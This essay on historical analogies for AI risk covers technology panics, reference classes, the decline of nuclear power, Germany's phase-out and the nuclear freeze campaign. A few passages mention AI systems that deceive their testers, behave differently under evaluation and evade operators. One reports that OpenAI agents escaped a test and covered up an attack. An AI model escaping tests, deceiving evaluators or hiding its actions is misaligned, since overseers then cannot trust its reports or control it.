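ITIF, the think tank behind the Luddite Award, interviewed Orben for a 2020 podcast, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, which introduces the subject as the work of "generations of fear mongers". Orben's own complaint is mainly about science. She observes that evidence did not settle the earlier fears and that people just moved on to the next technology. In later work, according to the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague warned that research on digital harms is too slow to let governments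 hold technology companies to account.

Orben also calls the precautionary principle extreme and says it could hold back useful technology. But she draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has come to depend on it and controlling it is slow and expensive. His argument is a problem for anyone who, like Basharzad, wants to wait for clear evidence. She adds that the past is often too different from the future to predict a new technology's effects, which counts against using her own cycle as a forecast.

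The cases in this research are mostly about media and young people. They are reasonably comparable to worries about teenagers and chatbots, where the feared harms, such as addiction and isolation, are familiar. They have little bearing on fears of losing control of AI, because people did not expect radio to pursue its own goals.

### Disasters that leave no trace

People have prevented some of the disasters they were warned about, so counting only the disasters that happened would wrongly class those warnings as false alarms. In the 1970s, chemists warned that certain gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Governments phased out the gases under the Montreal Protocol, and the layer is recovering.

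Campaigners can abuse this reply by claiming success whenever a predicted harm doesn't occur. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent huge sums correcting computers that might misread the date. Very little went wrong, even in countries that had done much less, so people still disagree about how much of the effort was necessary. The ozone case is stronger because scientists understood the chemistry and could measure the damage before the treaty took effect.

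Historians can't use their species' unbroken record of survival to tell whether a technology had a high or low chance of causing extinction, because only survivors can look back. Suppose 100 planets each develop a technology with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. About 50 planets survive, and their historians all find that no technology has ever wiped out their species. If the chance had been 1 percent, about 99 planets would have survived, and their historians would have found the same thing.

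This removes one reason for reassurance, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is high. It also applies only to extinction, because smaller disasters leave survivors to write about them. An advocate who expects AI to cause several serious accidents before one that causes extinction should therefore expect those accidents to appear in the record.

### Choosing a reference class

Counting many cases is one way to avoid picking a convenient example. A *reference class is* the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to predict its outcome. The choice of class can determine the prediction, as some invented numbers show.

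Suppose a researcher lists 20 past alarms about new technologies and finds that 2 came true, a rate of 10 percent. Suppose also that people building the technology raised 5 of those alarms, including both that came true. The rate in this smaller class is 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. Both rates are calculated correctly, and AI belongs to both classes because some of its builders have warned about it.

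The argument for using the smaller class is that builders know their technology well and usually have a commercial reason to keep quiet about its dangers. But Gebru and Andreessen both accuse AI companies of profiting from talk of danger. If they are right, the builders' warnings are weaker evidence than usual. Someone could also divide 20 cases in dozens of ways and report only the division that gave a striking result.

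The samples are also too small for a precise estimate. If the cases were random draws from a larger set, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 32 percent for the class of 20, and from about 5 to 85 percent for the class of 5. Reclassifying just 3 of the 18 false alarms as disasters that somebody averted would raise the rate for the whole list from 10 to 25 percent. The rate also doesn't measure how bad the harm was. A 10 percent chance would be tolerable for many kinds of damage, but a similar figure for human extinction alarmed Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

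Real attempts to argue from past cases have the same problem. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) describes a project in which Green and the forecasting expert Scott Armstrong asked experts for past situations that resembled the alarm over climate change. They received 71 suggestions and kept 26. Each involved a forecast of catastrophe from human effects on the environment, support from experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action. They judged that none of the forecasts had been accurate, and that government action had done harm in 20 of the 23 cases where governments acted. They predicted that the alarm over global warming would also do harm.

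The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the method but not the execution. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he checked the two cases he knew about, one of which was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had given the radon warnings a score that meant the truth was the opposite of the forecast, which would imply that breathing radon saves lives. Most experts think it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Gelman added that radon and power lines could only ever have harmed a limited number of people, which makes them a poor guide to a danger without an obvious upper limit. A reader of his post noticed that Green and Armstrong's list contained no accurate alarms.

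Green and Armstrong should have been worried that their method found no justified environmental alarm in history, because that probably means something is wrong with its criteria or its scoring. The world has since continued to warm, roughly as climate scientists projected. To their credit, they published their rules and scores, which let Gelman find the mistake. Mistakes are much harder to correct when someone just says that AI is like the printing press.

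### Do comparisons change minds?

In LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI. Some describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), while others describe how it works, how people relate to it, or its uses and effects. He thinks a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and that the danger is using one without noticing what it leaves out.

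His examples suggest that the choice can have large consequences. The American military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, which helped it expand its role in computer security and justify a new Cyber Command. In copyright suits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs call the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Others have compared the same programs to an art inspector who measures every picture and takes nothing away, which would make training lawful. We can't tell from these histories how much the words themselves mattered, because generals who already wanted a cyber command may have liked the word "cyberspace" for that reason.

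Experiments can separate the two, but the best-known one is not about AI. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about crime in a city. Readers were more likely to favor policing and punishment when the text called crime a "beast", and more likely to suggest social reforms when it called crime a "virus". *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) cites this work for the claim that metaphors have "enormous, often unnoticed, power" over thought, and applies that claim to AI. The result was more modest than that because, as Maas points out, most people preferred law and order whichever word they read, and "virus" only made that majority smaller. In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran similar experiments that included a version with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor.

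There seems to be no published experiment on whether comparing AI with nuclear power or radio changes what people want governments to do. Studies of AI metaphors have mostly addressed other questions. *From tools to thieves* (2025), for example, collected the metaphors the public uses for AI, because people often struggle to put their views of it into words. That is a sensible way to measure opinion, but it doesn't show whether metaphors change opinion, since someone who calls AI a thief probably disliked it already. Even the full political statements that Battiston and colleagues tested had only small, short-lived effects, so a passing comparison is unlikely to do much more.

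### Whether to use history at all

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks people should largely stop using analogies to argue about AI risk. He says an analogy gives the impression of a detailed model of how AI will behave when no such model exists. He also thinks people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, once compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack you as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever, which would suggest a safer outcome.

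Barnett allows analogies for explaining an idea or conveying a feeling. The chimpanzee example shows that good behavior early on can be followed by bad behavior, but not that this is likely. He also accepts an analogy as one example in a reference class, but only if the person using it has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that don't support their argument. Otherwise he wants direct arguments about how AI systems work.

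This is good advice about chimpanzees, but it is harder to follow for the future as a whole. Barnett expects AI to become part of society gradually and to be shaped by what customers want. This expectation extends the trends of 2024, so it also uses the past as a guide, though over a shorter period. Nobody can inspect an AI system that does not exist yet, so a direct argument about one has to start from experience with other systems, people or institutions.

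Rejecting every precedent also makes a forecast hard to check. Someone who believes that AI is unlike any earlier technology can dismiss every comparison, including those that would count against their forecast. They are then relying on intuition about a kind of machine that nobody has seen, with no record of similar predictions to check it against. Safety advocates are open to this criticism when they dismiss every past false alarm. Accelerationists are too when they treat a safe outcome as the default and ask only the other side for evidence.

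A historical example can also refute a sweeping claim. One clear case of *technological restraint*, a decision not to build or deploy something that was feasible and attractive to someone, is enough to disprove the common claim that nobody can stop a useful technology. But it can't show how often restraint works or whether it would work for AI.

Earlier technologies are probably a better guide to the politics of AI than to its dangers. The dangers depend largely on the machines themselves, which are what is most new about AI. Whether governments can restrain it, what they would have to give up to do so and what kind of pressure it would take all depend on companies, voters and rival states, which have changed much less since the first campaigns against nuclear power.

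## Nuclear power: what opposition did and what it cost

Marc Andreessen and many other accelerationists believe that fear destroyed nuclear power, which could have given the world plentiful electricity without smoke or carbon dioxide, and that fear of AI is about to do similar damage. They are partly right about nuclear power. Germany closed working reactors and burned more coal in their place, and people died from the smoke. But protest explains less of the decline than protesters or their critics tend to assume. American utilities were canceling reactors well before the Three Mile Island accident, which supposedly turned the country against nuclear power.

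### The American boom and its collapse

In the 1960s and early 1970s American utilities ordered more than 200 nuclear plants, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Manufacturers attracted early customers by selling complete plants at fixed prices, and lost a good deal of money on them. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, forecast that the country would have at least 825 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. It had about 100. (One large reactor produces roughly a gigawatt.)

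People often blame the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, argues that the cost of plants then under construction rose sharply and that the country stopped building as a result.

The dates do not fit very well with blaming the Three Mile Island accident for nuclear power's decline. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities also finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Their main problem was that customers used less electricity than expected. Demand had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, which doubles it in ten years, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. At 3 percent a year,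 a utility would need only about a third more power after ten years and could cancel most of its planned plants.

GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) listed five main reasons for cancelling or delaying power plants: slower growth in demand, trouble raising money, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about nuclear power, and construction problems. Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* (1983) called falling demand a bigger deterrent than regulation or local fears about safety. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that no utility would seriously consider a new nuclear plant, although some existing ones produced reliable and cheap power.

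### Why reactors became so expensive

Slow demand does not explain why the plants that utilities finished cost so much. Manufacturers usually make things more cheaply as they gain experience. Engineers measure this with a *learning rate*, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time total production doubles. If cost follows the curve C = C₁x^(−b), where x is the amount built so far, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). Forecasters commonly assume rates of 1 to 10 percent for reactors.

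Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, estimated a learning rate of minus 115 percent from 107 American plants. At that rate, a plant that cost $1 billion when the industry had built 10 gigawatts would cost $2.15 billion at 20 gigawatts and about $4.6 billion at 40. An average could hide designs that became cheaper, so they also examined the four standard designs that utilities built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three the first plant was the cheapest.

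Most of the extra money was spent outside the reactors themselves. For one common Westinghouse design, 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings. According to a 1988 government cost database, costs rose because safety rules multiplied, utilities and designers reacted to each new rule, and crews had to redo work as the design kept changing, which hurt morale.

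Regulators and managers share the blame for this. Regulators changed the rules often, and a new rule costs far more to meet when a plant is half built than during design. But many utilities also started building before their engineers had finished the plans. Interviews with workers found that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. They spent about a quarter of the lost time waiting for materials and tools, which has little to do with safety.

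Eash-Gates and colleagues could estimate the effect of safety rules on the cost of only one part of the plant, the containment building, an airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive gas in after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30 percent of the increase came from inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. Another 30 percent came from new designs, which engineers adopted partly for safety, so the full effect of safety concerns was probably larger. The building makes up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so these figures do not show how much regulation added to the whole.

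Plants under the same federal regulator also turned out very differently. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build and was fairly cheap, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee started up in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Costs stayed high long after the mass protests ended. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, cost more than twice the original $14 billion estimate.

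### France and South Korea

Supporters of nuclear power reply that the United States is an unusually bad example. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. Costs rose more slowly in most other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell steadily. The Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three researchers were employed, notes that South Korea began by importing large reactors that already worked. A single utility also designs, builds, owns and runs all the country's plants.

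Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that these were "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if a plant were built in one night. They therefore don't show how much interest a delay adds. For a plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion, spread evenly over construction and financed at 8 percent interest, the total is about $6 billion if construction takes five years and about $8 billion if it takes twelve.

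The critics also distrusted the data. For France, Lovering and colleagues relied on a state auditor's total of €73 billion. Koomey and colleagues put the total at €83 billion after adding engineering and labor costs the auditor had left out, and at €106 billion with interest. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent auditor had checked them. Costs in the other six countries mostly rose from the 1970s onward, even in the data Lovering and colleagues presented.

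The critics seem right that rising costs were normal, and Lovering and colleagues seem right that the American rise was extreme. High costs alone did not have to stop a country determined to pay them. French costs also rose, yet France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. It had a state-owned utility, a few standard designs and a government that had decided to go ahead after the oil crisis.

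### What the protesters achieved

Opponents of nuclear power marched, occupied building sites and went to court in many rich democracies, with very different results. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared the United States, Sweden, France and West Germany, and attributed the differences to their political institutions, specifically how easily outsiders could get a hearing and how easily the government could carry out its plans.

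| | Government could carry out its plans | Government often could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders could get a hearing** | Sweden | United States |
| **Outsiders were mostly shut out** | France | West Germany |

Opponents could delay projects most where the government was weak at carrying them out. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes German ecologists using the courts, the rules on nuclear waste and the powers of the federal states to hold up construction. Protest was just as widespread in France, but opponents there had few such ways to delay projects.

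Delay could hurt a utility even when the utility won its case. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a nuclear license. But a utility that had borrowed $3 billion at 10 percent paid $300 million in interest for every year of hearings. Opponents also won outright a few times. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished reactor. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion, never sold commercial power because state and county officials refused to help plan an evacuation.

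Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, compared 18 countries in the years before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Political institutions affected what the anti-nuclear movement achieved, but so did public opinion, splits among political leaders and the movement's demands. Opponents had an easier task in countries such as Denmark and Ireland, which had not yet built a plant, than in those that had already spent billions. Kolb believes that protest reduced nuclear programs, though he acknowledges that other scholars doubt it.

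Differences in danger do not explain where people protested after Chernobyl. Radioactive dust fell across Europe in patches, and radiation measured in some parts of France was up to 400 times the normal level. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests reported in newspapers in four countries and found that protest surged in Germany, rose a little in France and Switzerland, and did not change in the Netherlands. On the German side of one Rhine bridge, officials told children not to play on the grass, while on the French side they declared the lettuces harmless. German campaigners were already fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria and had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before the accident. The French movement had shrunk after the Socialists took office in 1981. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that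 a movement's success in blocking plants helped turn the public against nuclear power, which is nearly the reverse of the usual account.

In the United States, slower growth in electricity demand and expensive borrowing seem to have ended the boom in reactor orders. Changing rules and poor management then made many of the remaining plants ruinously expensive, and protesters added delay. These causes can't be given exact shares because they reinforced each other. Protest encouraged stricter rules, which lengthened construction and so raised interest costs. Later, some reactors that had run well for decades closed because they couldn't compete with cheap natural gas.

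### Germany's phase-out

Germany is a clearer case of politics stopping nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power had fought over building sites since the 1970s, and the Green Party grew partly out of their movement. In the autumn after Chernobyl, the Social Democrats called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. They took office with the Greens in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by about 2022, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). Angela Merkel's center-right coalition then extended the newer reactors' lives into the 2030s.

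On March 11, 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and an estimated 250,000 Germans joined protests over the following days and weeks. Merkel's government suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes for three months and took eight older reactors offline for testing. By the end of May it had decided to close every reactor by 2022, and the eight never restarted. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

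### The cost of doing without reactors

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), by Kharecha and Hansen, estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that without reactors, countries would have burned coal for about 95 percent of the missing electricity and gas for the rest. They used European estimates of how many people each fuel kills through accidents and air pollution.

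| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 |

Each terawatt-hour from a reactor therefore prevented about 27 deaths:

0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 − 0.074 ≈ 27.3

The world's reactors produced roughly 66,000 terawatt-hours in those years, which gives about 1.8 million prevented deaths. The death rate for coal, and therefore the result, is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. Critics accused Kharecha and Hansen of treating nuclear power as the only alternative to fossil fuels. The two denied this in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013). The criticism matters little for most of the period, because wind and solar generated very little electricity.

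Their estimate covers reactors that ran, so it doesn't show how many deaths more reactors would have prevented. The same death rates give a rough idea. If 100 more large reactors ran 80 percent of the time, they would produce about 700 terawatt-hours a year. That would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year if they replaced coal, about 2,000 if they replaced gas, and hardly any if they replaced wind or solar power. Nobody can say which source they would have replaced, and the American record suggests that fewer protests might not have led to 100 more reactors.

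The German estimate has a firmer basis because the reactors existed. Jarvis and colleagues trained a model on hourly records from German power plants, fuel prices, electricity demand, renewable output and the limits of the grid. The model predicted how much each plant would have produced each hour if the reactors had stayed open. They compared these predictions with actual output and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. They then estimated the extra pollution near each plant and its effect on health.

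Jarvis and colleagues first estimated that Germany's nuclear phaseout cost about $12 billion a year. In the published version (2022), they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The often-quoted figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, as in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, comes from an early draft and is probably too high.

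Even so, the phase-out looks hard to justify on safety grounds. United Nations scientists have firmly attributed very few deaths to Chernobyl's radiation beyond those among the first emergency workers, but a 2005 assessment projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. If closing Germany's reactors caused 1,100 deaths a year, it would have had to prevent an accident on that scale about every four years to avoid as many deaths as it caused. At 300 deaths a year, it would have had to prevent one about every 13 years. There has been one accident on that scale since nuclear power began. Accidents also do other harm, and Fukushima drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. But Jarvis and colleagues concluded that a government would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out's benefits to exceed its costs.

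Even so, 81 percent of people in Germany supported the policy in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that people remember a nuclear accident but cannot link a particular death to a particular coal plant.

### How party support changed

In the 1960s, nearly all parties in the rich democracies supported nuclear power. When it became controversial in the 1970s, governing parties tended to favor it and opposition parties tended to criticize it, whatever their ideology, according to research by Kitschelt that Kolb cites. In the United States, Republicans later became the more supportive party, while many Democrats sided with environmental groups that opposed it.

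American support has since grown in both parties. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59 percent of adults favored more nuclear power plants, up from 43 percent in 2020. Support had risen to 69 percent among Republicans and 52 percent among Democrats. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill to speed up reactor licensing, which President Biden signed. In 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Many Democrats changed their minds because of climate change. AI has also helped nuclear power, because data centers need so much electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed five years earlier because it could not compete with cheap gas.

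This is a modest reason to doubt that current party positions on AI are permanent. However, the change on nuclear power took about 40 years and required a new problem that made the technology look better.

### Three lessons for AI

Andreessen argues that excessive caution ruined nuclear power, which he considers a good technology. In a 2023 talk, reported in Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*, he said the precautionary principle "did not work well for the technology it was invented for". He is wrong about the principle's origin, since West German officials developed it while their country was building reactors quickly. He also conflated nuclear power with nuclear weapons by citing Ukraine, which Russia invaded after it gave up its nuclear arsenal. But he has a good point about the neglected harms of caution. People blame a safety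 regulator for an accident at a reactor it approved, but not for the smoke from a coal plant that ran because it approved no reactor. An AI regulator might have the same bias and give too little weight to medicines that were never discovered because it restricted AI.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who is skeptical of analogies, put the chance at 10 to 50 percent that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. They might ban it openly, extend a pause meant to be short, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build it. His example of a short pause that became permanent is Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium. His example of rules that worked like a ban is American nuclear power, though falling demand and poor management make this a weaker case than he suggests.

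Barnett thinks an AI pause would last by default. Safety advocates fear that a system might hide its intentions, and nobody knows how to prove that it isn't doing so. If governments required that proof before ending the pause, developers might need decades to supply it. People who wanted to protect jobs could also take over the cause and keep the ban in place. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so the first companies to resume could make a sudden leap, which would give governments another reason to wait.

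The German case only partly supports this. The moratorium became permanent because it returned the country to a phase-out plan that an earlier government had already negotiated and that a large movement and several parties supported. Barnett himself lists pauses that governments or scientists soon lifted, including the 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms and the 2014 American pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A pause seems more likely to last if a strong group already wanted a permanent ban before it began. The group Stop AI wants a permanent ban, but most Americans who want slower AI development do not want a complete stop.

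In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf draws nearly the opposite lesson. She argues that AI companies invoke the fear of nuclear disaster without accepting the discipline that nuclear power requires. Regulators check a nuclear plant piece by piece, including its software and its concrete, because small failures can combine into large ones. Sam Altman, by contrast, called for licenses for very powerful future models while complaining that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones. Khlaaf thinks that a developer who cannot stop today's models from discriminating or helping hackers would not be able to control a more powerful one.

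But Khlaaf does not want a general license to build AI. AI uses ordinary hardware and software, so a license broad enough to cover it could restrict computing in general and limit access to its basic tools to a privileged few. She would instead apply nuclear-style safety methods to high-risk uses. That would do little about an AI system that became dangerous during training, before anyone had chosen a use for it, but she considers this danger hypothetical.

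Nuclear history also shows the possible drawbacks of her approach. The detailed checks on concrete and steel that she admires are among those that slowed American construction. But much of the harm came from changing requirements during construction, so a regulator could avoid some of it by settling the rules before a developer begins a long and expensive training run. That would be difficult in AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

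### Where reactors and AI differ

Nuclear power and AI differ most in their worst cases. Chernobyl was a regional disaster, while some AI researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, an annual extinction risk of one in seven million amounts to about 1,100 expected deaths a year, equal to the highest estimate for Germany's nuclear phase-out. If delaying AI led to a million deaths a year through lost medical progress, the annual extinction risk would have to be at least one in 8,000 to balance them. Safety advocates such as Evan Hubinger believe the risk is far higher, while many skeptics believe it is far lower. This comparison assumes that a delay removes the risk. If it only postpones the same danger, it would do little to offset the million deaths a year.

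Harm from a reactor accident is also more local than harm from an AI accident would be. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, but it weakened with distance and time, and a government could evacuate the worst areas. Someone who steals or downloads an AI model can run copies of it anywhere. Data centers are much more like reactors, because they occupy a particular site, affect the neighbors and need local permits, and delays cost their owners interest. Nuclear history is therefore a better guide to local fights over data centers than to the control of AI models. However, a company can move a planned data center to a friendlier state more easily than a utility can move a power station away from its customers.

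Engineers can list the ways a reactor's parts fail, test them and add backups, because the parts behave the same whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI system might behave differently when it is tested, or try to get around its operators. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and tried to cover up their attack on another company. This is a reason for more caution than reactors require. It also makes Barnett's problem worse, because a system that can deceive its testers is harder to clear for release.

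AI also spreads much faster than nuclear power did. Utilities took years to build each reactor, which gave regulators and opponents time to act. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within roughly two months of its release. A slow licensing process might approve a model only after its competitors had made it obsolete, or act too late to stop a dangerous one.

International competition makes AI harder to restrain than nuclear power. When Germany closed its reactors, it bought more electricity from its neighbors and paid more for it, but France did not gain power over Germany by keeping its reactors. Barnett expects a country that broke an AI pause to become enormously rich. He also expects training to become so cheap that no ban could hold for long. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, an international ban that made chips ten times more expensive would lose its effect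 in seven to ten years. Better training methods would weaken it sooner. In his view, only worldwide surveillance could sustain a pause for more than a few decades. This is hard to reconcile with his fear that a pause would last too long, unless the pause lasted only in countries that obeyed it, which would be the worst outcome for them.

Substitutes matter because most of the deaths from abandoning nuclear power came from the coal that replaced it. If a government stopped companies from training more powerful models, people would keep using existing AI and do the remaining work themselves, neither of which pollutes the air as coal does. The main loss would be the benefits that more powerful AI would have brought, such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth. Those benefits might be far greater than those of a reactor, and existing tools might be a poor replacement, but nobody can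 measure this loss the way Jarvis and colleagues measured Germany's.

Among these differences, the possible size of a disaster and the chance of deception are reasons to restrict AI more than reactors, but competition and rapid spread make restrictions less likely to work. Researchers can judge that the German phase-out was probably a mistake because they can compare a known, limited accident risk with known deaths from coal. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the phase-out is weak evidence that restricting AI would also be a mistake.

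### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

Nuclear history better supports the worry that a restriction can continue after the case for it has weakened. Germany kept closing reactors after limiting climate change had become a central aim of its energy policy and after economists had estimated the deaths from coal. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The federal government never opened a permanent site for waste from commercial reactors, and the ban was still in force almost 50 years later.

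An AI pause "until it is safe" could end up like California's ban, particularly if nobody defines safety or is responsible for deciding when a system meets the definition. A law could instead expire on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it, so supporters would have to defend it again with current evidence. Safety advocates can reasonably object that the date might arrive while the danger remained and the companies had more money to spend on lobbying. A shorter pause with public tests for ending it would reduce both problems, but only if researchers could design tests that a deceptive system would fail.

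## Campaigns that limited a technology: the nuclear freeze, GM crops and geoengineering

Nuclear power had so many problems at once that it is hard to tell what its opponents achieved. The effects of some other campaigns are clearer. In the 1980s millions of Americans demanded an end to the nuclear arms race, in the 1990s Europeans kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of almost all their fields, and small groups have since stopped experiments on ways to cool the planet. AI safety advocates cite these cases against the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology, and in 2026 some campaigners chose the nuclear freeze as their model.

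### A demand anyone could understand

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense analyst, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Neither country would have to give up anything it already had.

President Lyndon Johnson had suggested a freeze in the 1960s. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a history based on Reagan's White House files, mentions a Quaker group that wanted the United States to freeze alone and another group that wanted a three-year moratorium on nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Forsberg left out nuclear power and asked the American and Soviet governments to freeze together. She thought most people avoided campaigns that involved technical arguments about one weapon or asked only their own side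 to stop, according to *Freeze AI!*, Garrison Lovely's article in The Nation, adapted from a book about the AI industry.

Her plan first became popular in western Massachusetts. Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, and other activists collected more than 12,000 signatures to put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. It won 59 percent of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried the same day. Voters in ten states and the District of Columbia later voted on a freeze, and only Arizona rejected it, according to *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, Cortright's (2022) review of Maar's book on the movement. In June 1982 roughly a million people rallied for the freeze in New York's Central Park, and polls found support of 70 percent or more.

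Some of this support was thin. A Newsweek poll in March 1982 found that 60 percent of Americans favored a freeze, but 43 percent had never heard of the campaign. Many people evidently liked the idea as soon as a pollster described it, as they do with many proposals to slow AI.

Churches were the campaign's most important allies. In 1983 the Catholic bishops called for immediate agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, in words that matched Forsberg's. Reagan had won Catholics by a single point in 1980, so his staff took notice. Maar found an anonymous memo from December 1982 that urged the White House to divide the bishops by raising "THE ABORTION ISSUE". Reagan also told evangelical leaders that a freeze would reward Soviet ambitions, although a Gallup poll found that evangelicals favored a freeze by more than three to one.

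### Congress and the 1984 election

Forsberg's campaign had planned to build local support for several years before going to Congress. Members of Congress introduced their own resolutions much sooner, and the organizers felt they had to support them. The House passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but it had no legal force and amendments had muddled its meaning. Within weeks the House also voted money for the MX, a ten-warhead missile that an actual freeze would have stopped.

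Congress was more effective when it used its control over spending. In December 1982 it had held up funds for making the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) described this in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* as the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapon. A separate campaign against the MX later helped cut the planned number from 200 to 50, which was a real limit but a much smaller one than Forsberg had asked for.

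Every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, including the nominee, Walter Mondale. Reagan opposed it and won 49 states. Kehler came to regret the alliance with politicians who had adopted the freeze mainly to show dissatisfaction with Reagan. Maar also blames the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield, because it let him promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze.

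The election was a poor test of support for the freeze, because the economy was growing fast and Reagan had spent the year presenting himself as a man of peace. Cortright, who took part in the movement's lobbying and has a stake in its reputation, argues that Maar overstates the damage. Membership of the peace group SANE kept rising after 1984, and Congress eventually cut off funds for nuclear tests. But the freeze, which had won its first votes in places that also voted for Reagan, had become the policy of Mondale, who lost nearly every state.

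### Did the freeze help end the arms race?

Lovely argues that the nuclear freeze campaign achieved more than it asked for. Reagan had entered office with officials who talked of surviving a nuclear war. In April 1982 he told protesters "I'm with you", and in 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. In Lovely's account, this change gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev the political room at home to negotiate, and the treaties that followed helped shrink both arsenals by more than 80 percent.

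The White House files support the first half of this argument. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote in 1982 that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge, and wanted to hide from activists how closely the staff was watching them. James Cicconi, an aide, advised adopting the language of a freeze to win over some of its supporters. This suggests that they took the movement seriously. The files are weaker evidence about the treaties, because an administration can change its language to quiet its critics without changing its policy.

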